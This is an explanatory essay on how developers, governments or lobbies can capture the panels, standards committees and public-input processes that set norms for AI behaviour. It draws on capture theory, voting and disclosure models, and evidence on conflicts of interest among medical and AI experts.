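# Capture of the bodies that set norms for AI

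## What is an AI norm-setting body, and when is it captured?

An AI norm-setting body is any panel, committee or public-input process whose job is to settle how AI systems should behave. It might decide what a chatbot should tell a teenager who mentions self-harm, or which tests a model must pass before release. Companies, governments and standards organisations all have to make such decisions, but they rarely make them alone. They convene these bodies partly for advice and partly for the authority that outside voices lend to a rule. A body is captured when one party, such as a developer, a government or a lobby, repeatedly turns the body's decisions away from the public interest and towards that party's own interests.

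Such bodies take several forms. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight specialists in fields such as psychology and psychiatry. That year it also ran a public-input process, which gathers views from people not appointed as experts, by surveying about a thousand people in different countries on how its models should behave. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes harmonised technical standards to accompany the European Union's AI Act. Once the EU officially cites one of these standards, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A drafting group of independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other organisations. In 2018, the European Commission appointed a government advisory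 panel of 52 people, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which issued ethics guidelines a year later.

Most research on capture concerns older and more powerful institutions, chiefly American agencies that regulate railways, airlines, banks or pollution. These agencies can fine companies or shut them out of a market. OpenAI's council can do neither, though its advice may change a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Some parts of capture theory therefore apply to AI better than others.

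### Seven steps at which a party can take control

A norm-setting body's work passes through seven steps, and a party that controls any one of them can change the result.

1. Convening and funding the body. Whoever pays can also stop paying.
2. Choosing the question. A panel that advises on how a chatbot should talk to children has no occasion to ask whether children should have the chatbot at all. Power over the questions and options is called agenda control.
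3. Choosing the participants, whether by appointment, by open call or by lot.
4. Supplying the evidence. Developers hold most of the data on how people use their models, so a panel may see only what a developer hands over.
5. Combining the opinions. The procedure that turns many views into one decision, such as a vote or an average, is the aggregation rule.
6. Turning the decision into rules or training data. A developer may write the decision into its model specification, a document that sets out how its AI should behave (Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its version a constitution). It may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Either way, staff have to convert a phrase like "be even-handed on contested questions" into instructions and examples,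 and they have a great deal of room in doing so.
7. Accepting the result or refusing it. A company can ignore its own council, and a European standard brings no presumption of compliance until the EU cites it.

### Why small groups win

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group usually will not act to further an interest they share, contrary to an assumption then common across the social sciences. Every member benefits if the group succeeds, including those who did nothing, and one person's effort hardly changes the odds. Each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others, even when all of them agree on the goal.

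Suppose a rule is worth *V* in total to a group of *n* identical members, and winning it costs *c*. A member who does all the work alone gains *V/n* − *c*. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, points out that each member gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. If a weaker testing rule would save two AI developers $10 million each, and a campaign for it costs $1 million, either one could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $9 million ahead. If the weaker rule costs ten million users $5 each, they lose $50 million between them, but no single user has a reason to spend even an afternoon opposing it.

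Large groups can overcome this with selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members insurance and journals. Consumers mostly have no such incentives. In a small group, the member with the most at stake tends to pay while the others ride free, so one dominant developer might fund a campaign that helps its whole industry. Olson conceded that his theory was of little use for philanthropic and religious organisations. This limit matters for AI because charities and foundation-funded groups take part in consultations without any financial stake in the result.

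In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine based at Stigler's university, he concluded from Olson that compact groups of producers would organise better than consumers. The state can coerce, which no company can do, and an industry can make use of that power. Often the industry will prefer a barrier against new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would arrive to share the cash. Voters do not stop this, since each loses too little to make it worth finding out.

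Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave weaker results, as he admitted.

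Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, citing mainly Stigler's line about industries acquiring regulation. His method is also flawed because he wanted to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Every regulation benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some.

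### Capture without payment

Stigler's politicians trade rules for votes and money. Later writers described routes to the same result that need no trade.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) studied what happens when a party floods an agency with material. American law obliges agencies to consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and it sets no limit on length or number. Well-funded groups send letters, technical memoranda and petitions at every stage. Groups with less money cannot keep up with the reading and drop out, so the agency then hears mainly from one side. Wagner called this information capture. It works even on officials determined to resist pressure, and it can happen when nobody planned it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to withholding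 information and sharing it selectively, so information capture in this wider sense is control of a body through the evidence it sees.

Wagner's main example was the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has a large professional staff. An AI panel of part-time experts has less capacity to read submissions, but many AI panels, unlike the agency, can ignore submissions or cap their length. The greater danger for them may be that developers withhold information, since an outside expert often has no other source for what a developer knows about its own model.

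James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with banks before the crash of 2008. Money was part of the answer, but Kwak thought that many regulators sincerely believed in what they were doing. He proposed that people more readily adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, of higher status, or in their social circle. He called the result cultural capture, in which members of a body take on a party's outlook through shared background, contacts or admiration. When staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's existing regulator.

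Kwak's experimental evidence comes from outside regulation. In one study, people offered more money in a bargaining game to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. In another, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although platoons were assigned at random. These experiments show that status and group membership sway people without good reason. They do not measure how much the same forces sway a regulator who has months to think and a file of evidence. Kwak also accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. AI still seems a likely place for it, because the people who know enough to sit on a technical panel often trained with, worked for or admire the people who build the models.

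### What a charge of capture must show

Capture can happen in so many ways that it is easy to see it everywhere, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars and journalists had done so. They proposed a stricter definition, under which regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They allow that the captor could also be a union or a group of activists. Influence is much broader and includes any effect that a party has on a decision.

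A charge of capture, on this view, has to do three things:

- give a defensible account of the public interest;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the special interest;
- show that the party which gained acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive is not enough, and neither is benefit. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the point with a letter of 1892 that historians have often quoted as proof of early capture. In it the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", he wrote, and with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter is good evidence of what one railway lawyer expected. It leaves open whether the commission went on to do it. (Olney also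 saw that a toothless commission could be useful to the railways because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, which is a reason for a developer to want an expert council.)

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is hard to meet. They think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for decades kept new airlines out of the main American routes, comes about as close as any to being fully demonstrated, but even there they find the proof of industry action and intent incomplete. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, but think it is more common for people to see capture where there is none. Most evidence of AI companies' intent will be in private messages, so a charge of capture may fail only because nobody outside the companies has read them.

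Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent also excludes some cases that the two later theories cover. If a flood of documents overwhelms a committee and no one meant it to, Wagner would still call it information capture, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. Nor would they use the term for a change in intellectual climate that firms did nothing to produce. Kwak agrees that what he describes need not meet their definition. The stricter usage seems better for accusations, since it separates a party that did something wrong from one that was merely lucky. It matters less for designing a panel, because the public is no better off when the harm is accidental.

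Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when special interests reduce a regulation's benefit but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter write that capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, where *B* is the benefits of the regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. If *B* is 100, *K* is 40 and *η* is zero, capture is weak if *C* is 50 and strong if *C* is 70. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

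In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson and Stigler to AI legislation and predicts that the largest technology firms will shape the rules meant to restrain them. He gives this as one of several reasons to pass few new laws and rely on general ones, such as those on fraud and negligence. The prediction may well be right, but if the capture is weak, it is not a reason to pass few laws, because weakly captured rules still do more good than none. Firms can also capture a process to get fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it has become the more common kind.

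### The test applied to an invented panel

Suppose a health ministry convenes a panel of twelve people to write rules for how chatbots answer questions about medicines. The panel's charter gives it one aim, to reduce the number of people harmed by bad advice or by getting no advice. The first draft requires every answer to open with a warning to see a doctor. The largest developer objects, sends the panel a study in which most users stopped reading at the warning and missed the dosage below it, and lobbies the members one by one. The panel drops the rule, and an independent trial later finds fewer dosing errors without the warning. The developer wanted this decision, worked for it and saves money by it, but it did not capture the panel, because the decision advanced the charter's aim.

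Now suppose the panel drafts a rule that developers must test their models for dangerous dosage advice and publish the failure rate. The same developer has already run such tests and knows its model does badly. It withholds the results and tells the panel no reliable test exists. It also offers to pay for the panel's secretariat, which then puts testing last on every agenda. Over three yearly revisions, the panel makes the rule voluntary, limits it to new products, and finally deletes it. Emails released in a lawsuit show managers planning each move to avoid bad publicity. This is capture because the charter supplies the account of the public interest, the revisions show the shift, and the emails and hidden tests show action and intent. The capture is weak if the panel's remaining rules still leave patients safer than no rules would.

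Patients would fare just as badly if there were no emails, money or hidden tests, but the panel had nine members who used to work for developers and honestly thought testing was premature. Under the strict definition, this would be capture only if the developer had arranged for those nine to be there. If the ministry picked them because they were the experts it knew, the fault would lie in how it chose the participants.

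### The missing yardstick

Capture was easier to identify in that example because the charter fixed the body's aim before anyone argued about its decisions. Many AI bodies have no such fixed aim. Their convenors ask them to work out what the public interest is on questions such as whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion, or how far it should defer to an adult who wants to take a risk. If the body's answer counts as the public interest by definition, nobody can capture the body, however it reached that answer. If it doesn't, anyone who alleges capture needs another source for the right answer.

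Carpenter and Moss ask only for a "defeasible" account, one that its author states openly and that others could show to be wrong. It might rest on what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or on a calculation of economic welfare, and they leave that choice open. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket using the aims that legislators have written into statutes. That helps with JTC 21, because the AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights among its purposes, but not with a company's own council, which has no statute to set out its aims. Relying on majorities raises the problem of whose majority should count, since the users, the citizens of the developer's home country and everyone else the model affects may want different things.

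The difficulty also arises outside AI. Even after the crash, Kwak could not prove that bank deregulation had been against the public interest as people could have known it at the time, because a sound policy can turn out badly and serious economists had defended this one. But banking at least had some agreed aims, such as keeping banks solvent. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Even that agreement is of little help to a norm-setting body, since a developer and its critics can both want to prevent harm and still disagree about which answers are harmful.

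An investigator can test how a panel was run, without assuming which answer serves the public better, by putting the same question to several other panels that the suspected party did not convene, fund or brief. If they mostly agree with the original panel, the party's influence probably changed little. If they agree with each other but differ from the original, something in how that panel was run changed the result. This comparison falls short of what Carpenter and Moss require because it does not establish which answer serves the public better.

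A written charter helps in judging capture only if the right party wrote it. A developer could define its council's purpose as helping users get more out of the product, follow every recommendation the council made, and pass any test based on that charter. Critics can likewise treat their own view as the public's and call every defeat capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that have made the accusation. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to defend a standard that neither side wrote for the dispute.

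## How little does it take to capture a committee?

Economists who model capture avoid needing an outside standard for judging norms by specifying what each decision is worth to everyone involved. In these models, a norm is bad if the committee's members lose by it, and the question is how much an outsider must spend to get it passed anyway. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that this can cost almost nothing, even though a committee has more people to bribe than a single official.

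### Five votes for five cents

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each member would lose $10 if a bad norm passed. Left alone, they would all vote no. A lobby then privately offers each member $11 for a pivotal yes vote, meaning one that changes the outcome, and one cent for any other yes vote. How much a member gains or loses depends on how the other four vote.

| Yes votes among the other four | Member votes no | Member votes yes |
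|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the norm fails either way) | $0 | +$0.01 |
| 2 (this member decides) | $0 | +$1.00 ($11 − $10) |
| 3 or 4 (the norm passes either way) | −$10.00 | −$9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so no member needs to guess what the others will do. All five vote yes, which means no single vote is pivotal. The lobby therefore owes nobody $11 and has spent five cents to impose a loss of $50. An official with sole power over the norm would have held out for at least $10. The committee is cheaper to capture because the norm can pass without any particular member's consent, so no member can protect themselves by refusing.

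The same scheme works on a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help the members, because each of them then gains by breaking the agreement.

### What raises the price

Dal Bó assumed that the lobby sees how each member voted. If the ballot is secret, the lobby can pay only for the result, and it must compensate a bare majority in full, here three members at $10 each, or $30. It must also pay $30 if it can see the votes but can offer only a flat sum for a yes vote, with nothing extra if that vote decides the outcome.

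Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) found, in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, that flat offers become cheaper again when members are unsure of each other's preferences. In their main example, three members decide by majority, and each privately knows how much they would lose if the proposal passed, an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who bribes only two members must pay each of them 1, the most they could lose, for a total of 2. If she bribes all three, each is less likely to be pivotal and will accept less. A member with loss *v* votes yes when the bribe exceeds *v* times the chance of being pivotal. If the other two vote yes whenever their own losses are below *v*, that chance is 2*v*(1 − *v*). The product, 2*v*²(1 − *v*), never exceeds 8/27, so a bribe just above 8/27 wins over all three members, at a total cost of about 0.89. The total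 cost rises with the size of the committee, but less than proportionally. Louis-Sidois and Musolff think the result has implications for expert committees such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration.

The members must also believe the lobby's promises. Dal Bó thought this natural for a large corporation that deals with one committee after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. But if the scheme works, the lobby never has to pay the $11, so nobody sees it do so. Members would have to judge the promise by how the company has treated other people who helped it.

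Personal accountability also makes capture more expensive. If voting yes harms each member's reputation by the equivalent of $2, whatever the outcome, the lobby has to compensate all five, and its price rises from five cents to $10.

Members are even harder to buy if they can make binding agreements with each other. Before any lobby arrives, they could sign an enforceable agreement that anyone who votes yes must pay those who vote no, and set the penalty as high as they like. Political parties can enforce such deals among legislators, but expert panels seldom have a similar way to do so. Dal Bó suggested instead adding a clause to the committee's constitution that lets members switch to a unanimity rule by secret vote after they have heard the offers. If any one member can force the switch, the lobby must compensate all five, which costs $50. If the switch takes three votes, the cost is $30,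 and if it takes all five, it is only $10. But letting any one member force the switch also gives every member a veto over good norms.

Requiring unanimity also makes it hard for a lobby to get a bad rule adopted but easy to block a good one. Suppose a good norm needs all five votes, each member would lose $10 if it failed, and the lobby wants to block it. The lobby offers $11 for a no vote that decides the outcome and one cent for any other no vote. By the same reasoning as before, all five vote no, and the lobby again pays five cents.

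Dal Bó's model has only one lobby. Costless capture disappears if a second lobby bids for the same votes, but it can survive if a rival must pay even a small amount to enter the contest.

### Paying an expert to stay silent

Companies seldom hand cash to officials or experts. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, listed what firms use instead: the hope of a later job, personal friendship, refraining from public criticism of an agency, and help for the politicians who have power over it. Research grants and early access to a new model could influence an AI expert in the same way. A benefit can stand in for cash if the expert values it and expects it to depend on what they do. No contract could promise a job to whoever casts the pivotal vote, but managers may well be most grateful to that person, and panel members can guess this.

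Such favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the expert. An expert may value a $10,000 trip at only $8,000, and secret favours carry legal risks. Laffont and Tirole therefore assumed that a firm spends $(1 + *λ*) to give an expert a benefit worth $1, where *λ* is the extra cost per dollar of making side payments.

In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly and relies on an agency to find out how cheaply the firm could produce. The agency either finds proof that the firm is efficient or finds nothing, and it can hide proof but cannot forge it. If Congress sees the proof, it pays the firm no more than necessary. Otherwise the firm keeps an extra profit, *S*, which is what it stands to gain if the agency hides the proof.

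The firm will spend at most *S* to keep the proof hidden, and the most this can deliver to the agency is *S*/(1 + *λ*). If Congress pays the agency *w*₁ for proof and *w*₀ for a report that it found nothing, the agency reports honestly when

*w*₁ − *w*₀ ≥ *S*/(1 + *λ*).

With a stake of 100 and a *λ* of 0.25, the reward for honesty must be at least 100/1.25 = 80 to prevent capture. If the reward were only 70, the firm could offer a benefit worth 75 at a cost of 93.75 and still come out ahead.

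Only findings that hurt the firm need this reward, because the firm is happy for the rest to come out. An AI evaluator might earn a similar bonus for proving that an AI system is dangerous. Such a bonus is safe in the theoretical model because nobody can forge evidence there. But real evaluators often have to judge whether an answer counts as a failure, and a large bonus would encourage them to label too many answers as failures.

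Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to shrink the stake. Their Congress moves the firm closer to a contract that simply repays its costs, so an efficient firm gains less by passing for an inefficient one, but the firm also makes less effort to cut costs. An AI regulator could similarly respond to a bad finding with extra safeguards instead of a cancelled launch. If that halved the developer's stake, the necessary reward would fall from 80 to 40, but the public would get weaker protection from the worst models. Raising *λ*, for example by banning gifts and side jobs, also lowers the reward. It would fall to 20 if every dollar of benefit cost the firm five.

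Interest groups on opposite sides can reinforce each other. Laffont and Tirole considered a polluting firm whose neighbours want it to produce less. The firm wants Congress to stay ignorant so that it can keep its extra profit. The neighbours want the same because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output, and therefore less pollution. As long as the firm has to stay open, better organised neighbours increase its profit. Consumers gain when the truth comes out, but they have no influence by this route even if they organise, because the regulatory agency's power lies in hiding information from Congress. Users of AI would face the same handicap, on top of the difficulty of organising that Olson described.

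All of this assumes that Congress serves the public, an assumption Laffont and Tirole called "clearly an oversimplification". A developer's own expert council has nobody in that role, because the company that would have to pay 80 to keep the council honest also has 100 at stake.

### Controlling the evidence

A party that holds all the evidence may be able to capture a committee without paying anyone. But the classic theory of disclosure implies that developers gain little by withholding test results if they cannot lie about them and the panel knows they have them. Developers with above-average results publish. The panel then assumes that the silent ones are below average, so the best of those publish too, and so on until only those with the worst results stay silent and the panel can infer what they are withholding.

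The argument breaks down when a developer might really have no results. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, modelled this case, in which silence may mean either bad evidence or none. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the panel thinks there is a probability *p* that the developer has measured it. Developers publish scores above some cutoff *x*. At the cutoff, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so *x* is also the score that the panel attributes to a silent developer:

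*x* = [(1 − *p*) × 5 + *p* × (*x*/10) × (*x*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*x*/10)].

The top line adds the average score of an unmeasured model, 5, to the average of the hidden scores, *x*/2, each weighted by its probability. If *p* is one half, *x* is about 4.1, so even a panel that reasons perfectly will treat a model with a hidden score of 1 as nearly average. If *p* is 0.9, *x* falls to about 2.4. Requiring developers to register every test before running it would therefore make silence more damaging to them, even if they didn't have to publish the results.

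Real panels probably reason less well. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) cites experiments in which people were not sceptical enough about selected evidence, and it models an audience that averages whatever it sees. In its example, a fifth of all findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the full record averages 5. A single source that wants a high figure would show only 9s. If an opponent shows an equal number of 4s, the average falls to 6.5, which is still too high even though every finding is true and both sides had equal space. Cao and Sun's solution is to give each side's studies a fixed weight before anyone knows the results, and to leave a study's slot empty if its owner withholds it. The first side can then fill only a fifth of its slots and its opponent four fifths, so the average is 5.

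So a rival source helps, but not always enough. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that if disclosure is free and nobody can submit false evidence, competing sources leave the decision maker at least as well off as a single one. But Kartik and colleagues showed that when disclosure is costly, an extra source can leave the decision maker worse off, even if it opposes the first. Each party discloses less because it expects the other's evidence to partly correct the suspicion its own silence creates.

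When hiding evidence costs a source money, adding another source always helps and makes the others disclose more. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Comparable penalties for developers that conceal test results would also make a panel's other sources more useful.

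A company can also mislead a panel with other people's research by passing on only the studies that suit it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which models industrial propaganda aimed at policymakers, found that this works best when the question is hard, each study is small and many scientists are working on the question. Under those conditions, chance alone will produce some results that suit the company. Research on how chatbots affect their users could easily fit that description.

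### Controlling the order of votes

Whoever sets a committee's agenda may be able to choose the winner even when the evidence is complete and the members vote honestly. Suppose a panel of nine must decide what a chatbot does when a user asks for its opinion on abortion. The chatbot could refuse, summarise both sides or give an opinion. The panel members fall into three groups of three.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
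|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Summarise | Give opinion |
| Informative | Summarise | Give opinion | Refuse |
| Frank | Give opinion | Refuse | Summarise |

The frank members dislike a summary most because they think it treats weak and strong arguments alike. By six votes to three, the panel prefers refusing over summarising, summarising over giving an opinion, and giving an opinion over refusing. The chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between refusing and summarising, refusing wins and then loses to giving an opinion. Whichever option the chair holds back until the second vote will win.

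Members who foresee this can vote tactically. The cautious group, knowing that refusal would lose to their last choice in the final vote, could back the summary in the first round, and it would then win. But a chair who expects tactical voting can pick a different order, and each of the three options still wins under one of the possible orders.

This power depends on the circular pattern of preferences. If one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote and members vote sincerely, it wins whatever the order of the votes, and a chair who dislikes it can stop it only by keeping it off the ballot. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a real decision in which a large flying club had to choose its fleet by majority vote in a single meeting. The researchers were members of the club, with preferences about the aircraft and a chance to shape the agenda.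 They concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough on its own to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of those circumstances was.

### What the models predict for AI panels

AI panels look vulnerable on most of these counts. The stakes are large. If an unfavourable report would cost a developer $50 million, Laffont and Tirole's condition with a *λ* of 0.25 implies that the panel would have to be paid $40 million to report honestly, far more than any panel fee. There are few leading developers, so they can act as a single lobby when a proposed rule would hurt them all. Expertise is scarce, which makes *λ* low, because a job offer costs a company little if it wanted to hire the person anyway. The scarcity also makes it harder for a panel to know which tests a developer has run.

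None of this shows how often capture happens. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spent on politics, and costless capture could explain that. But spending would also be low if money bought little influence and the groups got their benefits for other reasons. A lobby's accounts can't show which explanation is right, because a successful scheme of Dal Bó's kind would add only five cents to its recorded spending. Moss and Carpenter judged that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators. If a committee would be cheap to capture, that is a good reason to change its rules, but showing that anyone captured it requires evidence from that committee's record.

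## Does money change what experts recommend, and do independence rules help?

Medicine has the longest record of how experts behave when they have ties to the companies they judge. Many doctors who write treatment guidelines or advise governments on drug approvals also consult for drug makers or own shares in them. This gives them a conflict of interest, a private stake that could bias their judgement. Since the late 1990s, researchers have compared these doctors' recommendations with those of colleagues without such ties.

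Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies to estimate how much more often documents favoured a drug or device when their authors or committee members had financial conflicts. A relative risk of 1.26, for example, means 26% more often.

| Type of document | Documents compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
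|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All four separate intervals include 1, which would mean no difference. Only the interval for the combined estimate excludes 1, and Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. The evidence on individual committee members is more precise. Across 17,816 votes, members with conflicts were 14% more likely to favour approval, with an interval of 7% to 21%.

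These estimates could still mislead because, in 15 of the 21 studies, the documents may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. If experts with company ties mostly judged better drugs, they would approve more of them even without bias. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. They also found no sign that documents were more favourable when most of their authors had conflicts than when a minority did, although they had little data on this.

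### Ties to one company and ties to several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16).

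The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) expresses the same results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those tied only to the sponsor and 84% for those who served only on the sponsor's advisory board.

Ties to competing firms may offset each other, or a scientist whom every company wants to hire may depend less on any one of them. The gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could also be partly due to chance, because finding a significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ.

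Ties to several companies may protect less against bias on an AI panel than on a drug committee. A drug committee judges one company's product, and that company's competitors may benefit if the product is rejected. A rule requiring all AI developers to publish their test results would affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same direction, so an expert with ties to all three might have more reason to oppose it than an expert with ties to one.

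One biased vote changes a committee's decision only if the other votes are evenly split. Suppose 11 members vote independently, each with a 52% chance of voting yes. The other ten split evenly about 24% of the time, so raising one member's chance from 52% to 63% makes approval only 2.7 percentage points more likely. Raising it from 52% to 84% makes approval 7.8 points more likely. Members of a real committee all see the same evidence, which makes even splits rarer, but a biased member may also persuade others.

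Research on outcomes also suggests that the effects are small. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a study by Joseph Golec and James Cooper in which committees with a conflicted member backed approval 70.0% of the time and other committees 69.1%. When the conflict favoured the drug, committees backed approval 80% of the time, but the FDA approved 90% of the drugs in that group. Golec and Cooper also found that conflicted committees seldom surprised stock market investors, but this is weaker evidence because investors who knew about the conflicts would have expected biased votes.

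### Did the money change their minds?

A company has good reason to hire experts who already like its products. If it does, paid experts will vote in its favor more often even when the money has changed nobody's opinion. Studies that compare experts with and without financial ties cannot distinguish this selection from an effect of payment.

Researchers can separate the effect of working for a side from that side's choice of sympathetic experts by assigning experts to sides at random. Murrie and Boccaccini did this with psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for American courts, as they describe in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014). In real trials, experts hired by opposing sides tended to score the same offender in their own side's favour, but lawyers might have picked sympathetic experts. For the experiment, published as *Are Forensic Experts Biased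 by the Side That Retained Them?*, the researchers paid 108 experts to score the same offenders' files and misled them, at random, into thinking they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution score above about 80% of defence scores.

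So employment can bias experts even when they were not chosen for their views. The experiment involved a single job in a contest with two declared sides, and it found the effect in only some experts. An expert whom a developer pays for advice is in a similar position, unlike a professor with an old research grant.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. The drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because unfavourable results were less likely to be published, and it shrank once medical journals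 required researchers to register trials in advance. Company funding can therefore mislead even a committee whose members have no ties to the company.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on an AI panel, but it would be feasible. A convenor could randomly assign members to be paid by a developer or by an independent fund, tell them who is paying, and give them all the same evidence. Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a developer's grant with those who narrowly missed out. If only the winners moved towards the developer's position over the next two years, the money would be the likely cause.

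If payment changes experts' minds, ending the payment may help, at least over time. If companies instead choose experts who already agree with them, an expert who gives up a consultancy will bring the same opinions to the panel, so the convenor has to look for people with other views.

### Company money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, an early attempt to measure technology companies' funding of academics, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 58% had received such funding, and 97% had some past financial tie, counting graduate fellowships, internships and jobs. Another 16 ethics researchers had CVs with too little information to classify.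 Even if none of them had ever taken company money, the figures would still be 39% and 65%. These were elite universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warned against generalising to all academics.

Newer work covers more of the field but has less complete information about each researcher. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The industry share is a minimum because it omits unacknowledged funding, including papers by a company's own researchers that don't name the company as a funder. Company researchers still contributed to only a small minority of AI papers in 2025,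 according to Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*.

AI companies have more influence on research than their share of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability research from five AI companies and six American universities. The universities produced about twice as many papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, and only academics now published research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes risks of models already in use, such as persuasion or medical errors. An AI panel that relies on published research will therefore know more about the questions that companies chose to study.

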